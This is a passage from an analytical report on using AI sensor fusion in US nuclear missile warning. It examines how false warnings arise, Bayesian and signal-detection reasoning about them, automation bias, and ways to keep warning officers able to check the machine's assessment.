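The official descriptions of FORGE do not mention machine learning. Automated processing can consist entirely of fixed rules, as it did in 1980, so FORGE does not prove that AI already judges nuclear warnings. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* does describe AI as processing satellite data in seconds and helping operators identify threats. But Lockheed Martin builds the SBIRS satellites and is promoting its products, so this is weaker evidence than a squadron's acceptance of a particular system would be. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026) still described existing warning systems as semi-automated and improvements from AI as a possibility.

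### What officials want from AI

Senior officers have been fairly open about wanting AI in nuclear command and control. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI should process large amounts of data and help leaders decide faster, but must never decide for them. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports similar views from a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. Major General Ty Neuman argued that there would be too much data for people to process fast enough. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told worried listeners that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

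Gebara's assurance is about the launch decision. It does not cover how much of the warning that reaches the president would come from a machine's judgment, or what the officer who passes it on could check. A president could make the launch decision personally and still base it on a false report that nobody on watch had been able to question.

Neuman said that if the data going into an AI system are corrupted, there is no way to tell whether the output is sound, so a person has to make sure the data are exactly right. Neuman was speaking about nuclear command and communications in general, but the same reasoning is a good argument for giving missile-warning officers sensor data.

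In a public debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI in missile warning. Every minute people spend working out what is happening leaves the president less time to decide. Mineiro thought the military should use software if it can classify a launch and predict its path sooner.

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that wrote Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, took the other side. He asked what data anyone could use to train an AI system for nuclear war, since there has never been one between nuclear powers. Such a system might perform well for years in peacetime, so that people came to trust it, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also points to the lack of crisis data, and adds that people may have neither the time nor the information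 to challenge a neural network's conclusion. But Messmer accepts Mineiro's argument that faster analysis could give leaders more time.

The lack of training data is a stronger objection to using AI to declare "attack in progress, high confidence" than to using it to assess a single track. Satellites detect hundreds of real launches a year, which provides plenty of data for teaching software to tell a rocket motor from reflected sunlight. No comparable data exist for teaching it to recognise a nuclear attack, or to judge how confident it should be that hundreds of simultaneous tracks are real. Scharre's position is also less one-sided than the debate might suggest. In 2024 Scharre and a colleague wrote that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) returns to that argument.

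Faster warnings can cause trouble even when they are accurate. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an event means. They may put forces on alert before anyone understands the warning, and the other side may then react to the alert. Pacific Command aircraft took off in much this way in June 1980. The time software saves early on helps only if people use it to check the warning.

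### The sergeant of 2028

The best-known description of an officer cut off from the data is a fictional scenario in *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). Jack Nichols, a Space Force sergeant at Buckley in 2028, has always checked warnings against the sensor's settings and raw output. He loses access to the raw data after a modernisation brings in new sensors and machine learning. When the system reports an incoming missile, he has less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and pass it on.

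None of the public evidence described here shows that such a display exists or that the Space Force has decided to build one, so it should be treated as a scenario. The operators interviewed about the attacks of 2020 and 2024 were examining individual tracks, and operators still look at them in Stengel's description of the false-track software. But the plans for central processing, automatic correlation and fewer false tracks all move work from the crew to the software. The Space Force could arrive at Nichols's console through a series of reasonable upgrades without setting out to build it.

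The two-minute limit also weakens Mineiro's argument. If the limit is roughly right for real crews, even instant software would save less than two minutes at this stage, out of a thirty-minute flight. Commanders might be able to save more time later, when they compare reports and brief the president, but removing the operator's access to the data would not help with that.

Falcone and colleagues worry that operators will overestimate the system because it will correctly report "no attack" almost all the time. Even a broken system that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day so far. Years of correct "no attack" reports are evidence that a system rarely raises false alarms, but they are almost no evidence of whether it would detect a real attack or whether an alarm would be genuine.

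Falcone and colleagues also worry that missile launches are too rare to provide enough training data, so developers will have to rely on simulations, which may contain mistaken intelligence about foreign weapons. A system trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misjudge a new North Korean one. The Buckley crews see enough launches to make the shortage less severe than Falcone and colleagues suggest, but most of those are of shorter-range missiles. Unfamiliar weapons remain a concern, and Stengel acknowledged that developers would have to add new weapons to the training scenarios as countries built them.

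As a remedy, they propose changing nuclear policy. The president can currently launch while an attack is still on its way. Under their alternative, "decide under attack", the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. In the story, Nichols is relieved to hear that there will now be time to verify the warning after reporting it.

The extra time would be valuable to the president because other sensors might confirm or contradict the report, and if the report were false, no missiles would arrive. It would help Nichols less because he still cannot see the raw data. An officer in his position could telephone a radar site or wait for another report, but the console would keep showing him the same conclusion.

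## Which errors could be caught from a fused assessment alone

An officer who sees only "attack in progress, high confidence" could catch some false warnings, mainly those that look absurd or arrive at an absurd time. The evidence that would expose most errors is in sensor reports that the officer no longer receives.

| Error | Evidence that exposes it | Does an officer with only the fused assessment have it? |
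|---|---|---|
| Sunlight or another natural phenomenon mistaken for a launch | The infrared readings; a satellite at a different angle; radars that detect nothing | No. The officer can only judge whether an attack is plausible |
| Test data entering before fusion | Working sensors that detect nothing; the test schedule | Only the schedule, if someone sent it to the post |
| A fault after fusion | The sensor reports; the original assessment; another post's copy | Only by asking another post, or if the fault produces nonsense |
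| A new missile type that the software misclassifies | Measurements from later in the flight; knowledge of what other countries are testing | Not the measurements. The officer has to wait for the software to correct itself |
| Deliberate false signals | A sensor or communication line that the attacker has not reached | No, and a competent attacker would choose a plausible moment |

### Where the error enters

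Natural phenomena will keep producing false reports. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

A glint of sunlight depends on the angle between the Sun, the cloud and the satellite, so a satellite elsewhere should not detect it. Under the same instruction, satellite coverage of a theatre counted as fully capable only if two satellites could view the whole area. An officer can't tell from the words "high confidence" whether one satellite or two detected the launch.

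The confidence level may still indicate which kinds of sensor detected an attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe a system in which NORAD's confidence depends partly on how many separate sensor systems have reported an attack. An officer who knew this rule could infer from "high confidence" that both satellites and radars had detected something. But this inference is valid only if the software is working correctly, and the officer needs to check whether it is.

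Test data can produce a flawless assessment of an attack that is not happening, as in November 1979. Without sensor reports, the officer can catch this error mainly by knowing that a test is under way. That worked in March 1980, but it cannot work when nobody knows that test data have reached the live system.

A fault after fusion is the easiest of the five to catch without sensor data, because a correct assessment still exists somewhere and a telephone call may be enough to find it. But the officer needs a reason to call. The faulty chip of June 1980 gave crews plenty of reasons, but a fault that changed one plausible number into another might give none. Counting errors are also hard to see from a total. The 2011 instruction warned of "double release", in which one site reports a single missile under two track numbers. An officer could notice this by seeing two tracks follow the same path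 at the same time, but not from an assessment that shows only "two missiles".

When North Korea tested an unfamiliar missile in January 2022, the first readings suggested that it might reach the Aleutian Islands or the California coast, according to Lillis, Starr and Liebermann in *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US*. NORAD and US Northern Command dismissed those readings within minutes, and the missile fell into the sea between China and Japan. Meanwhile, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped some flights on the West Coast for about 15 minutes.

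Jeffrey Lewis, a weapons researcher, told Lillis and colleagues that early estimates are sometimes wrong because nobody can calculate a missile's path properly until its engine stops. The War Zone's *Incoming North Korean Missile Warning Prompted FAA's Mysterious Air Traffic Halt* (2022) adds that the missile's fast, flat trajectory may have made it harder to classify. If Lewis is right, raw infrared data might not have produced a reliable estimate any sooner, since the necessary measurements did not exist yet. Knowing how provisional the estimate was would have helped. An officer watching the track could see that the engine was still burning, which a line reading "threat to the West Coast" does not show.

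The FAA was in roughly the position of an officer with only a fused assessment. As The War Zone reports, air traffic staff received a message that NORAD had advised of a manoeuvring vehicle affecting airspace from the Aleutians to Los Angeles. Sixteen minutes later, NORAD advised that it had come down. (NORAD denies that it issued a warning and says the FAA made its own decision to stop flights.)

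Deliberate false signals are the hardest to catch. Falcone and colleagues describe two ways to spoof a system, or feed it false data, which are hiding real missiles and inventing fake ones. They think a nuclear rival would be more likely to hide missiles, to give Washington less time to respond, while a weaker state or a terrorist group would be more likely to invent them, perhaps to start a war between two other countries.

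Satellites can expose an attacker who has corrupted only a radar, and single-sensor reports can expose one who has corrupted only the fusion software. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing false signal across several systems could defeat even their own proposal for a delayed response. The remaining evidence might then be physical. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, describes satellite sensors that detect the light, radiation and electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. If the predicted impact time passes and working sensors detect no explosion, the warning was almost certainly false, but this evidence arrives too late for a president who wants to launch before the missiles land.

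### What processing cannot add

Let Y stand for whether an attack is under way, X for everything the sensors record, and A for the fused assessment. If the software calculates A from X, then

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. Processing can make information easier to use, but it cannot add information about the event. The software may also compare the readings with stored signatures of earlier launches, which helps it to interpret the readings but is not another observation of what is happening tonight.

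The officer faces the same limit. A judgment based on A alone can't contain more information about the attack than A does, however experienced the officer is. If the officer also has some other evidence, C, the total is

I(Y; A, C) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; C | A)

The last term is what C adds for someone who already knows A. C could be context, such as the state of relations between the two countries, or independent evidence, such as a radar report that does not pass through the fusion software. Without either, the last term is zero no matter how hard the person thinks.

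The two sides of the inequality can be equal, because a good summary may keep everything in the sensor data that bears on whether there is an attack. The inequality therefore does not prove that a fused assessment is a poor guide. On an ordinary day, an officer might lose nothing by seeing only the summary.

If the software fails by basing its assessment A on a test scenario instead of sensor data, I(Y; A) falls to zero, even though the sensors contain as much information as before. An officer who sees only A cannot distinguish this failure from normal operation unless the assessment is implausible.

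### Working out the odds

To illustrate how much independent evidence can be worth, suppose that the odds of an attack during any eight-hour shift are 1 to 1,000,000, or about one attack in nine hundred years. Suppose also that the software reports 99% of real attacks and falsely reports an attack on 0.01% of other shifts, or about once in nine years.

*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies Bayes' theorem to attack warnings in its odds form:

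odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if attack) / P(evidence if no attack)

For the fused message, this gives

(1 / 1,000,000) × (0.99 / 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

So the chance that the attack is real is about 1%, even though the software is very accurate. Now suppose the officer looks at an independent sensor that would miss an attack 1% of the time, and it shows nothing. If there is no attack, the sensor will almost certainly show nothing, so the odds become

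0.01 × (0.01 / 1) = 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. The same method covers some variations:

| What the officer has | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| The fused message | About 1 in 100 |
| The message, and a working independent sensor that shows nothing | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, but with a 10% chance that the sensor's link is dead | About 1 in 900 |
| The message, and an equally accurate independent sensor that also reports an attack | About 99% |
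| The message, and a second display fed by the same software | Still about 1 in 100 |

A 1% chance of nuclear attack is enough to justify some precautions, such as starting bomber engines. A chance of 1 in 10,000 gives commanders a much better reason to hold back. The dead link makes roughly a tenfold difference, so the officer also needs to know whether the silent sensor is working.

The last two rows may look identical on the watch floor, since two screens show an attack in both cases. An officer who mistook the second display for independent evidence would go from 1% to 99% without learning anything new. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues study this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In their model, an informative AI recommendation can worsen a person's decisions if it relies on evidence the person already has and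 then counts twice. Extra screens are therefore useful only if officers know which equipment feeds each one.

The chance that a warning is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If the odds of an attack during a crisis were 1 to 1,000, the fused message alone would raise the chance to about 91%. If an independent sensor then reported nothing, the chance would fall to about 9%. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods the United States and Russia would want evidence from both satellites and radars before launching, but that in a crisis either one might be enough. If so, leaders would require less confirmation in a crisis, even though an unconfirmed message would be more persuasive then.

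The machine's confidence level cannot replace this calculation. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the Soviet system reported its false launches in 1983 with the "highest" confidence, while Petrov put the odds of an attack at 50/50. Even his estimate may have been too high. With a message as accurate as the one above, he would have needed to start from odds of about 1 to 10,000 to reach 50/50.

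Some accounts, including *Man and Machine* (2013), report a 99.9% likelihood of attack for the 1960 alarm, which is even harder to believe. Starting from a prior probability of one in a million, that figure would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a billion. Nobody could have established such a rate for a radar that had been operating for four days.

All these inputs are guesses. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such figures may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence to base them on. The starting odds could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But if the second sensor misses only 1% of attacks and shows nothing, it cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of about a hundred, whatever they were at the start.

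### Skill, evidence and a silent failure

The calculation treats the officer as a perfect reasoner. Psychologists measure how well people actually tell two things apart with the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For an officer checking warnings, a hit means rejecting a false warning and a false alarm means rejecting a real one. An officer who rejects 90% of false warnings and 5% of real ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. An officer who rejects half of each has a d′ of 0 and cannot tell them apart.

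The index d′ measures how well an officer tells real warnings from false ones, separately from how readily the officer rejects warnings. An officer with a d′ of 2 could catch 64% of false warnings while rejecting 5% of real ones or, by doubting warnings more readily, catch 88% while rejecting 20%.

Gan and Gan use this index to model an organisation that cuts back on practice as its automated checker improves. They sum the squared d′ of three sources: the evidence available to untrained people, the skill of trained staff, and the checker. The first contributes 0.25, enough on its own to catch only 13% of errors. Across the three checkers modelled, the checker's contribution rises from 2.25 to 6.25 to 16, while that of skill falls from 5.12 to 2.46 to 0.48.

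| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated. The recovery in the last column depends on retraining, which can't happen during a half-hour missile flight, so only the first moments of a failure are relevant to a warning officer.

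Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can respond to a failure by accepting more false alarms. With the best checker, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the errors caught at first failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. That could be sensible when staff review software and can hold back doubtful work. In a warning post, it would mean rejecting one real attack in five, unless the officer's doubt led to another check instead.

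The model's figures also apply only when staff know that the checker has failed. In a silent failure, they go on trusting it. Extending Gan and Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect if the checker begins to treat every error as normal and staff still give its verdict the usual weight. With the least informative checker, they would catch about 62% of errors instead of 75%. With the most informative one, they would trust the verdict so much that their own evidence would barely count, and they would catch about 7% of errors instead of 21.5%. That is hardly more than the 5% of correct items they would reject anyway.

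In Gan and Gan's model, staff can still examine the work itself when the checker fails. An officer with only a fused assessment could be worse off than any of them. If the officer has no sensor data and no useful context, they have nothing to apply their skills to, and d′ is 0 however good their training was.

### The case for trusting the machine

Fusion software may make fewer errors than people. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. Experiments on other tasks suggest that people can fail to use good advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports on a task of judging videos of faces. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about the right answer. People's unaided decisions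 contained about 15%, and their decisions after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker also does better overall. It misses 8.8% of errors, averaged over working and failed periods, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker.

But a person does not have to be more accurate than the software to be useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which uses emergency doctors' decisions about admitting patients as a case study, proposes a better test. It asks whether the person's judgment contains information about the outcome that is not in the data available to the algorithm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies a version of this test to college advisers. In symbols, there is no sign that the person adds anything if

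D ⊥ Y | X

which means that, once the algorithm's data X are known, the person's decision D reveals nothing more about the outcome Y.

An officer with only a fused assessment could pass this test through context alone. An officer who rereads the same infrared data as the software would not pass it, because those data are already part of X, but could still catch a fault in the software. Independence from the sensor and independence from the software help catch different errors. A separate radar can reveal that a satellite has registered sunlight as a launch, while the satellite's own report is enough to expose test data in the fusion computer.

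Average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the officer and the software make the same mistakes. If the software in the example produces a false warning every nine years, an officer who catches half of them would reduce the uncaught ones to one every eighteen years, even if the officer is generally a much worse judge than the software. The officer may also doubt some real attacks, which is a good reason to have doubt trigger a further check rather than a veto.

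Lack of time is a stronger objection, at least to giving officers raw data. According to Barrett and colleagues, leaders may have up to half an hour to decide about an ICBM but effectively no time if a submarine fires a missile from close to the coast. No officer can examine the returns behind hundreds of tracks that quickly. Comparing two processed reports is much faster, and crews settled the false alarm of November 1979 that way in about six minutes. The shortage of time is therefore a reason to give officers single-sensor reports, with the raw returns available for doubtful tracks. Giving them only the fused result might save time, but officers gain little from receiving an alarm sooner if they cannot resolve it.

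People also misread displays, as the crew of the Vincennes did, but an officer without sensor data has to rely more heavily on context, which can be just as misleading. Nuño and Standley recount how two US Army privates in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft on radar on the morning of 7 December 1941. They tested the equipment, found no fault and reported what they had seen. Headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly bombers, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began within minutes. The privates had read the radar correctly, but headquarters misjudged the report because of what it thought it already knew. Nuño and Standley worry that an enemy could encourage this kind of mistake by causing false alarms until operators stopped believing the system.

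A second machine may be the best alternative to a human checker. It could read all the returns in seconds, and it would not get bored or lose skill through lack of practice. Its value would depend on how much its mistakes differed from the first machine's. If each machine accepts 1% of false warnings and their errors are independent, both will accept one false warning in 10,000. If each accepts half of the false warnings that the other accepts, the rate rises to one in 200.

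*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the term "false agreement" for cases in which two models checking a false claim both accept it. Nothing then alerts the people relying on them to the error. Missile-tracking software is very different from a language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But two warning systems could easily fail together if one contractor built both and trained them on the same simulated missiles.

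The way a warning post combines the two results also matters. If each machine independently detects 90% of real attacks, at least one will detect 99% of them, but both will detect only 81%. Nuño and Standley describe a similar problem, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome", with nuclear detonation sensors. If the ground software waits for several sensors to agree before it issues a report, it produces fewer false alarms but misses more real explosions.

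Showing the officer both results, including any disagreement, would be safer. The officer would again have a second feed, much like the crews of 1979 and 1980. But when the two machines disagreed, the officer would still need the sensor reports, and enough skill to read them, to work out which was right.

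## Keeping people able to read sensor data

The main proposals address different parts of the problem. Engineers can restore officers' access to sensor reports, but officers have to practice reading them throughout their service. Neither access nor practice helps an officer who accepts the machine's answer without looking at the reports.

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum amount of practice | Skill | Hours of officers' time |
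| Tests with planted errors | Skill, by revealing its loss | Preparing cases and a separate test system |
| Surprise scenarios | Skill and the habit of checking | Instructors and simulator time |
| Single-sensor feeds beside the fused result | Access | More for the officer to look at |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | The habit of checking, awareness and some skill | Extra time on each event |
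| A separate data analyst | Access and skill, for a few people | About five more staff |
| More time for the president to decide | None of these, but a false warning does less harm | Missiles that an enemy could destroy during the wait |

### Minimum practice

US regulations set a minimum amount of recent practice for two comparable jobs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they can resume. The Code's *Pilot qualification* rule requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly or an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more in front of a check pilot, including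 one takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

Both rules count activity, which is easier than measuring skill. The pilot rule does not specify how much automation the pilot may use. If the Space Force copied the reactor rule, an officer could meet it by reading fused assessments for 60 hours a quarter without opening a satellite report. Gan and Gan point out that the reactor rules also require operators to pass an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year.

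Tracking manual practice has proved difficult in aviation. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. In its 2016 report *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure.

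The auditors visited nine airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. A pilot who did evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" when someone is grading them. This is a sensible way to pass, but the evaluation then does not measure hand-flying. Warning officers would probably do the same if they could see the machine's answer during a test.

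The FAA's training rule, which airlines had until 2019 to follow, added practice in flying arrivals and departures manually and in handling unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines on manual flying and monitoring, but they are not required to follow it.

None of this evidence shows how much skill a minimum preserves, because it doesn't compare people who had to meet one with similar people who didn't. The best support for a minimum is indirect and comes from the finding that recent practice predicts a pilot's hand-flying better than total experience does. A useful minimum for warning officers would count the events they had judged from sensor data before seeing the software's classification. This need not add much work, because the crews at Buckley already replay old events.

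The minimum should also include a margin. Suppose a unit had to take faulty software out of service for several months, and new training took four months to have any effect. In Gan and Gan's example, capability falls by 10% each period, so about 73% (0.9³) is left after three periods. To have enough throughout, the unit would need to start with about 1.37 times the capability it required.

### Testing with planted errors

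A unit can't learn from its daily results whether officers could manage without the software, so it has to test them. Gan and Gan describe a general method, which a warning unit could apply as follows:

1. List the errors that officers should be able to catch, such as reflected sunlight, stray test data or a corrupted missile count.
2. Collect cases that the officers have never seen and that independent experts have already classified. The real launches can come from the archives. Where there are too few genuine errors, plant some in recordings of ordinary nights.
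3. Have officers judge each case from the sensor data alone, within the time limit they would have on watch.
4. Give them a comparable set of new cases with the software's answer showing, and make that answer wrong in some of them.
5. Count the real launches they reject as well as the false warnings they accept.

The last step prevents an officer from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything. Comparing the third and fourth steps shows whether an officer lacks the skill or is deferring to the software. The unit should also periodically run the software by itself on new cases, because a drop in its score can reveal an unnoticed fault.

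A test like this needs to be surprisingly large. The sensitivity index d′ compares H, the share of false warnings that the officer rejects, with F, the share of real launches that the officer rejects. The usual approximation for its standard error is

SE² = H(1 − H) / (n₁ × h²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ × f²)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of false and real cases, and h and f are the heights of the standard bell curve at the points corresponding to H and F. Take an officer who rejects 50 of 100 false warnings and 5 of 100 real launches. The officer's d′ is 1.64, and

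SE² = 0.016 + 0.045 = 0.061

so the standard error is about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from roughly 1.2 to 2.1. In practical terms, an officer with this score who rejects 5% of real launches might catch anywhere from 32% to 68% of false warnings.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the real launches, because the officer rejected only five of them. By chance, the officer could have rejected three, which would have given a d′ of 1.88, or seven, which would have given 1.48. Using 400 real launches reduces the standard error to 0.16, and Buckley's crews see at least that many missiles.

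Detecting a decline is even harder, because both tests contain error. With 100 cases of each kind, a fall from catching 50% of false warnings to catching 25% would be barely statistically significant. Averaging the scores of twenty officers would show much more reliably whether the unit was getting worse, but not which officers needed help. At two minutes a case, a 200-case test would also take each officer nearly seven hours.

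Even in a large test, officers know that errors are coming, so they will probably do better than on an ordinary night. Planting errors in the live system would remove this advantage, but it would risk repeating the accident of November 1979, when test data reached the warning computers and fighters took off. Warning units therefore have to run these tests on separate equipment and treat the results as optimistic. The results also apply only to the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant.

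### Training for surprises

Ordinary exercises may teach crews to recognise the exercise rather than a real problem. The aviation auditors cite a 2013 NASA study that presented pilots with abnormal events, either in the scripted form common in airline training or in less predictable conditions. The researchers concluded that skills practised in training may not carry over well to real flights. They suggested turning off the automation in training so that pilots learn to identify a problem without automated alerts.

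Patriot crews had a similar weakness in 2003, and the Defense Science Board recommended surprise scenarios. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warn against simply replaying the mistakes of 2003, since the next war will produce different ones. They want operators who expect the software to be wrong occasionally without distrusting everything it reports. A warning crew's exercises should therefore include attacks that the software reports correctly, launches that it misses, and false alarms. The Berlin experiments support this variety, because students who had experienced one kind of failure became more careful only about that kind.

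Hawley and Mares also describe a unit that trained on new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. It completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance targets. Commanders who only counted completed exercises would have missed this. Drzymala and colleagues recommend scoring skills as well as outcomes, since evaluators often recorded only outcomes. A crew can destroy the missile or avoid hitting a friendly aircraft by luck.

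They also recommend teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, since Patriot courses concentrated on procedures. These proposals come from interviews with soldiers and are reasonable but untested. They note that Patriot operators rarely practise long periods of monitoring until they deploy, when they may work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch. This problem should be easier to solve in missile warning, because crews have long watches all year. A unit could run a surprise simulator exercise straight after a quiet night, when the officers are tired.

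### Separate feeds on the screen

Keeping single-sensor reports beside the fused assessment is the most direct way to restore crews' access to sensor data. It also has the best record in missile warning, where crews relied on separate feeds during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But those errors were glaring, and recent studies of medical scans suggest that people need skill to benefit from seeing the raw data when an error is subtle.

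In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. They had the raw images both times. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, and how often they gave the same scans that rating without AI.

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
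|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the inexperienced readers did as well as the experts, so they could apparently read these scans, but they deferred to the AI when its reading differed from theirs. Each group had so few readers that personality could explain part of the difference. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* gives a weaker hint of the same effect. Trainees tended to rate cancer as more likely when AI assisted them, though this did not significantly change the overall category they gave each scan. Readers were about as consistent with the AI as without it.

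According to Hawley and Mares, more than ten years of research after the Vincennes shot down an airliner persuaded the US Navy that marginally skilled operators could not develop the situation awareness they needed, however sophisticated their equipment. If that is right, a unit that restores the separate feeds but not the practice in reading them will help mainly its most experienced officers.

Extra feeds also add to the workload, especially during a large attack. Designers can limit the added work by showing only each sensor's count, the time of its last report and whether it is working. This information would have been enough to show that the attacks reported in 1979 and 1980 were false. Officers could open the tracks or raw returns when the counts disagreed.

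### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A display can also make the officer commit to a judgment before showing the software's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own. Committing first should also help with awareness and provide some practice.

The software's verdict can influence people before they open a case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system that labelled scans as normal or not normal in the radiologists' worklist. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans in the AI software and switched to a different program for the others, because doubtful cases were easier to discuss with colleagues when everyone's marks were in the same program. Still, the label had affected how they read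 a scan before they had looked at it. A warning post would need to keep the verdict out of the queue, the colours and the alarm tones. It could not hide the verdict completely, because the alarm itself indicates that something looks like a missile.

The closest military trial is reassuring, but it does not show whether judging the data before seeing advice makes a difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of the wings and tail. The cadets then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. They switched slightly more than half as often as 702 young, university-educated members of the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters had described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which suggests that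 they were weighing the advice.

Everyone in this experiment made a judgment before seeing the advice, so the experiment did not test what happens when the advice comes first. The cadets were also better at the task than the public to begin with, and researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier. Switching answers less often is not always good, because some of the advice was right.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed 66 mariners and nautical students, who assessed a traffic situation before seeing an assistant's recommendation. They reported rarely changing their plans afterwards. But the assistant was never wrong, so the survey did not test whether assessing a situation first helps people catch errors.

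Radiologists have more experience with this arrangement, which they call second-reader mode. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of AI aids for finding small growths in the lungs. In most of these studies, the radiologist read first. Radiologists found about 39% more of the growths with AI than without it, but four of the five studies that counted false positives reported more of them with AI. The AI helped radiologists notice growths they had missed, whereas an officer facing a false warning has to do the opposite and dismiss something the system reported. The analysis compared reading with and without AI, so it does not establish whether the person or the AI should read first.

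Reading first and then checking the AI's marks added an average of 78 seconds per case, although the confidence interval ran from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. A 78-second delay would take up about 4% of an ICBM's flight, but more than a fifth of the six minutes that Iran's missiles were in the air in January 2020.

The extra workload may be manageable on a quiet night. Sodders's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month is about nine an hour. If each took an extra 78 seconds, the crew would have roughly twelve more minutes of work per hour, shared among several people. This is only a rough indication, because the 78 seconds comes from reading lung scans, which is very different from judging missile tracks. In a large attack, with hundreds of tracks at once, the crew could not judge each one first.

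The more serious objection is that judging first would slow reports of real attacks. A post could avoid most of the delay by sending the software's report immediately, marked as unverified, while an officer who has not seen it judges the sensor data. Theatre warning already works somewhat like this, since users hear the first report while the Missile Warning Center is still checking it. But commanders may act on the unverified report, as Strategic Air Command did in June 1980 when its crews started their engines. The arrangement is therefore safe only if the precautions they take are easy to reverse and do not alarm the other side.

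Disagreeing with the software should be as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. A console that lets an officer confirm a reported launch with one button but requires a written explanation for doubting it would encourage the same behaviour.

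Judging first also leaves a record. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, discusses measuring automation bias by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice. A warning unit could do this in every exercise if its consoles saved both the first and final judgments. The study also describes conflicting evidence on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, so a unit should measure the effect under its own time limits.

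### A separate analyst

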